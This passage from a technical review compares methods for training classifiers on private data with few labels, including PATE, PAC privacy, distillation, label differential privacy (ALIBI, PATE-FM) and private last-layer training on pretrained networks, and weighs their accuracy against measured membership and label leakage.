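The teachers could also learn from the public images and so need fewer private labels. Since FixMatch can do well on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels, 250 teachers trained that way would need about 10,000 labels in total. That is fewer than PATE normally uses, but still far more than 500.

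In *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy*, Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas (2026) use a single training set instead of splitting the data among teachers. The developers secretly choose this set from many candidates, arranged so that each person has a 50% chance of being in it. They compare the predictions that the candidates lead to, and add more noise where those predictions vary more. After each answer, they recalculate the noise to allow for what an attacker could already have worked out. A student trained on 210,000 private labels for public ImageNet pictures reached 91.86% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and no membership attack on that student can be right more than 50.49% of the time.

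Zhu and colleagues compare this limit to an ε of 0.02, but the two are equivalent only in the attack accuracy they allow. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, their privacy budget would allow a true positive rate of about 0.17%, compared with 0.10% for an ε of 0.02. Both rates are very low, and the more important difference is that their guarantee is an average over the random choice of training set, whereas differential privacy holds for every training set.

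### What theory says about public unlabelled data

Public records can make private learning easier by reducing the number of candidate models. Suppose a hospital wants to predict a disease whenever one blood value is above a cut-off. Infinitely many cut-offs are possible, but if the hospital has public, unlabelled blood values from 1,000 people, it needs to consider only the 1,001 cut-offs that divide those people differently.

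The hospital then counts the errors that each of the 1,001 cut-offs makes on its private labelled patients, and picks one at random with probability proportional to

$$e^{-\varepsilon\cdot\text{errors}/2}$$

Adding or removing one patient changes each count by at most 1, and this is enough to make the choice ε-differentially private. With 95% probability, the chosen cut-off makes at most

$$\frac{2}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{1{,}001}{0.05}$$

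more errors than the best one, or about 20 when ε is 1. Twenty errors is 4% of 500 patients but only 0.04% of 50,000. Public data therefore make the problem manageable, but privacy still costs much more when there are few labelled patients.

This method doesn't carry over directly to neural networks, because they can label 1,000 images in far too many ways to list. PATE avoids this problem by labelling one image at a time.

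The theory is more favourable if only the labels are private. *Antipodes of Label Differential Privacy* cites a proof by Beimel, Nissim and Stemmer that such a learner needs about as many examples as one without privacy. The proof does not account for constant factors, the effect of ε or computing time, all of which matter in practice. *On Theoretical Limits of Learning with Label Differential Privacy* (2025) finds that protecting only the labels makes learning much faster than protecting everything if people randomise their own labels before handing them over. The improvement is only a constant factor if a trusted developer collects the true labels and adds noise later.

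### Distillation without a guarantee

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's defence, distillation for membership privacy, also uses unlabelled reference records but doesn't split the private data. The developers train one unprotected classifier on all the private labelled records. They then select reference records on which its predictions are confident, and train a second classifier to reproduce those predictions. They release only the second classifier.

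Confident predictions are safer because a single training record is less likely to have influenced them. But they carry less information, so choosing only the most confident ones lowers the second classifier's accuracy.

In the tests below, each cell gives the classifier's accuracy, followed by that of an attack with access to its parameters:

| Data | No defence | Adversarial regularisation | Distillation |
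|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase100 | 76.0% / 77.1% | 56.5% / 55.8% | 74.1% / 55.3% |
| Texas100 | 48.7% / 84.0% | 33.5% / 58.2% | 48.6% / 55.3% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-12 | 65.2% / 72.2% | 26.5% / 51.4% | 63.1% / 53.7% |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 67.5% / 77.9% | 53.4% / 51.9% | 65.0% / 51.3% |

Distillation kept far more accuracy at similar leakage. The reference records can be private too, and attacks could not reliably identify which ones the developers had used. When Shejwalkar and Houmansadr replaced the reference records with synthetic images on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 65.0% to between 53.0% and 57.5%, depending on how many images they generated. *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (2021), a survey, describes variants of distillation that use only the private training set.

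None of this guarantees privacy, because a private record can still affect the first classifier's predictions on similar reference records, and the second classifier learns from those predictions. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tried one attack designed for their defence, which did no better than guessing, and left other adapted attacks to future work. They also scored attacks only by average accuracy. In Aerni and colleagues' tests, data-free distillation, a closely related method, exposed far more canaries than ordinary members, so anyone using Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's defence should test it with canaries too. Their defence also needs a reasonably good first classifier, which in their experiments had at least 10,000 labelled records.

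### When only the labels are private

If a company gives every employee a chest X-ray, it is no secret whose X-rays are in the data, but the diagnoses are still private. Label differential privacy fits this situation. It uses the usual definition of differential privacy, except that two datasets are neighbours if they contain the same inputs and differ in one label.

The simplest way to achieve it is randomised response, which survey researchers invented so that people could answer awkward questions honestly. The developers replace each label at random, once, before training. With $K$ classes, they keep the true label with probability

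$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+K-1}$$

and otherwise choose one of the other classes at random. With three diagnoses and an ε of 1, a label of "pneumonia" stays the same 57.6% of the time and becomes each of the other two 21.2% of the time. The first figure is $e$ times the second, which is exactly the ratio that an ε of 1 allows. With 10 classes the true label survives only 23.2% of the time, and with 100 classes only 2.7%.

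*Deep Learning with Label Differential Privacy* (Ghazi, Golowich and colleagues, 2021) improves on this by first ruling out unlikely classes. Suppose there are 10 classes, and a model that hasn't seen the label gives 50% to one, 40% to another and little to the rest. Choosing only between the top two keeps the true label 73.1% of the time when it is one of them, which works out to 65.8% of the time overall. Ghazi and colleagues prove that no method with the same ε returns the true label more often, if the model's probabilities are right. These probabilities can come from an earlier stage of training or from self-supervised learning on the inputs.

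*Antipodes of Label Differential Privacy* describes two further methods. One of them, ALIBI, writes each label as a list with a 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, then adds Laplace noise to every entry. During training, it repeatedly combines this noisy list with the classifier's current prediction to estimate the true label. This does not weaken the privacy guarantee because the noisy list never changes.

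PATE-FM combines PATE with FixMatch. Because the images aren't secret, each teacher can train on all of them unlabelled, plus its own share of the labels. The student uses the same images. On CIFAR-10, 200 teachers had 250 labels each, and the student needed only 500 answers from them. In another run with 800 teachers, the teachers' votes were right only 60.8% of the time, but a student with 250 answers reached 86.9% accuracy.

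The last column below estimates ε from an attack that tries to guess planted wrong labels:

| Data | Method | Accuracy | Guaranteed ε | ε measured by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PATE-FM | 93.7% | 1.6 | 0.0–0.9 |
| | ALIBI | 94.0% | 8.0 | 2.9–4.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | PATE-FM | 69.9% | 715 | 0.4–1.0 |
| | ALIBI | 71.4% | 6.3 | 2.8–3.5 |

On CIFAR-100, PATE-FM's privacy guarantee is useless, but it leaked less than ALIBI under this attack. A stronger attack might reverse that result, so a developer who needs a guarantee should choose ALIBI for this dataset. PATE-FM also took 1,000 to 1,500 times as much computation. Both methods used all 50,000 labels, so the results don't show how either would perform with 500.

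Neither method hides membership, because label differential privacy protects only the labels. A program that ignored the labels and published every training image would satisfy it with ε = 0. PATE-FM's student is also a FixMatch classifier trained on a few hundred labels, and *Semi-Leak* showed that this kind of model can reveal which unlabelled examples were in its training set.

Label differential privacy doesn't always keep labels secret. *Does Label Differential Privacy Prevent Label Inference Attacks?* (2022) shows that an attacker can sometimes infer labels accurately even when ε is only 0.1. If an X-ray clearly shows pneumonia, an attacker can get the diagnosis from any good classifier's prediction, whether or not the classifier trained on that patient's label. The guarantee limits only how much more the attacker can learn because that label was used in training. *Machine Learning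 with Privacy for Protected Attributes* (2025) extends label differential privacy to other private features, and warns that an attacker may be able to identify people from the features left public.

### When the unlabelled records are private too

The easiest way to protect private unlabelled records is not to train on them, because a classifier can't leak records that weren't used to train it. Developers can start with a network pretrained on public images and use DP-SGD to train a small final layer on the labelled private records.

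A linear layer with 512 input features and 10 classes has only 5,130 parameters. In the best case, with 500 labels and a μ of 1, its accumulated noise is about 0.14 times as long as its accumulated signal, compared with 2.4 times for the 1.5-million-parameter FixMatch network.

Results depend heavily on the private images. Mokhtari and colleagues report 94.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ε of 1 for a network pretrained on ImageNet. Medical images are harder. The table gives results on retina photographs, where AUC measures how well the classifier detects disease, not how well an attack works:

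| Public pretraining | Part trained privately | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Small network on hand-designed features | 63.7% | 66.4% | 67.4% | 69.3% |
| ImageNet | Last layer | 67.7% | 68.7% | 69.1% | 73.2% |
| ImageNet | Whole network | 69.3% | 79.2% | 80.8% | 83.6% |

Training only the last layer missed much of the possible gain, except at the strictest privacy setting. The best published classifier without privacy reached 95.1%. On chest X-rays at an ε of 1, a linear classifier did better with hand-designed features than with pretrained ones. These datasets have tens or hundreds of thousands of labelled images, so a hospital with 500 labelled images should expect worse results.

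If there are no suitable public images, developers can use DP-SGD to train an encoder on the unlabelled private records, then train the last layer privately on the labelled ones. Google's VaultGemma is an example of private self-supervised training for text, since a language model learns by predicting the next token and needs no labels. Self-supervised training avoids FixMatch's problem of unlabelled images contributing nothing until the classifier is confident about them. With 15,000 images, a μ of 1 and the same 1.5 million parameters, the accumulated noise would be about 0.08 times as long as the signal in the best case. The ratio would be worse in real training, and many encoders are much larger.

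The training task also has to treat each image separately, for example by hiding part of it and training the network to fill in the gap. Contrastive learning would break the guarantee because it compares images. For labelled patients whose images are used in both stages, each stage uses part of the privacy budget. If the encoder has a μ of 0.8 and the last layer a μ of 0.6, the combined μ is 1.

### Whether public data are really public

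Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Position*, object to calling a model private when it learned mostly from web data, because differential privacy then protects only the records used in the final stage of training. The model may still memorise and reveal the rest, including information that people shared for a different purpose or that someone else posted about them. ImageNet, for example, includes pictures of children and nudity. If someone finds their own data in a "private" model, the only explanation is that the developers didn't consider it worth protecting.

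This objection is serious because the best results rely heavily on web data. On ImageNet, private training from scratch reached about 39% accuracy at an ε of 8, while a model pretrained on 4 billion web images reached 86.8% at an ε of 1. Tramèr and colleagues suggest using curated sources, or data whose owners have agreed to this use, but it is not yet known whether these can match web data. The strongest pretrained models are also often too large to run on a phone or laptop, so people may have to send their private data to a company to use them.

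They also doubt that the usual tests are very informative about sensitive data. ImageNet has a label for every class in CIFAR-10, so a network pretrained on ImageNet has already learned what it is supposed to learn privately. The gap between Mokhtari and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 and on retinal images supports this. A hospital should test a pretrained network on the kind of images the hospital uses.

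### When no formal guarantee is required

Developers who want to keep using FixMatch on private data can still reduce leakage. He and colleagues tried three simple defences on CIFAR-100 with 4,000 labels, alongside their flawed DP-SGD test:

| Defence | Accuracy | Attack AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0% | 0.918 |
| Stopping at 70% of the usual steps | 49.0% | 0.695 |
| Returning only the top class | 53.0% | 0.906 |
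| Averaging four networks | 54.9% | 0.905 |

Early stopping helped by far the most, but it lowered accuracy by 4 points. It works here because leakage rises sharply late in training. Returning only the top class hardly helps, since the attacker can still compare the answers for different altered copies of an image. Averaging fails because all four networks trained on the same images, so they are probably overconfident about the same members. Using fewer unlabelled images per batch may be worth trying before early stopping, as it greatly reduced leakage in the 500-label experiments and lowered accuracy very little.

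He et al. tested these defences only against their own attack and measured the results only by AUC. The defences haven't been tested against LiRA, canaries or an attack that measures the distance to the decision boundary, and there are no figures for their performance at a low false positive rate or for labelled members separately.

| What must stay private | Option | What it protects | Main requirement |
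|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled records, with many labels | PATE | Membership, with a guarantee | Public unlabelled records and thousands of private labels |
| Labelled records, if no guarantee is needed | Distillation | Membership, against tested attacks | Similar unlabelled records and a good first classifier |
| Labels only | ALIBI or PATE-FM | Labels, but not membership | Inputs that are not secret, and many labels |
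| All records, with few labels | Public pretraining and a private last layer | Membership of the private records, with a guarantee | Public data that are similar and acceptable to use |
| All records, with no suitable public data | Private self-supervised pretraining and a private last layer | Membership, with a guarantee | A very large unlabelled collection |
| All records, if no guarantee is needed | FixMatch with fewer unlabelled images per batch and early stopping | Membership, only partly | Tests with stronger attacks, separately for labelled and unlabelled members |
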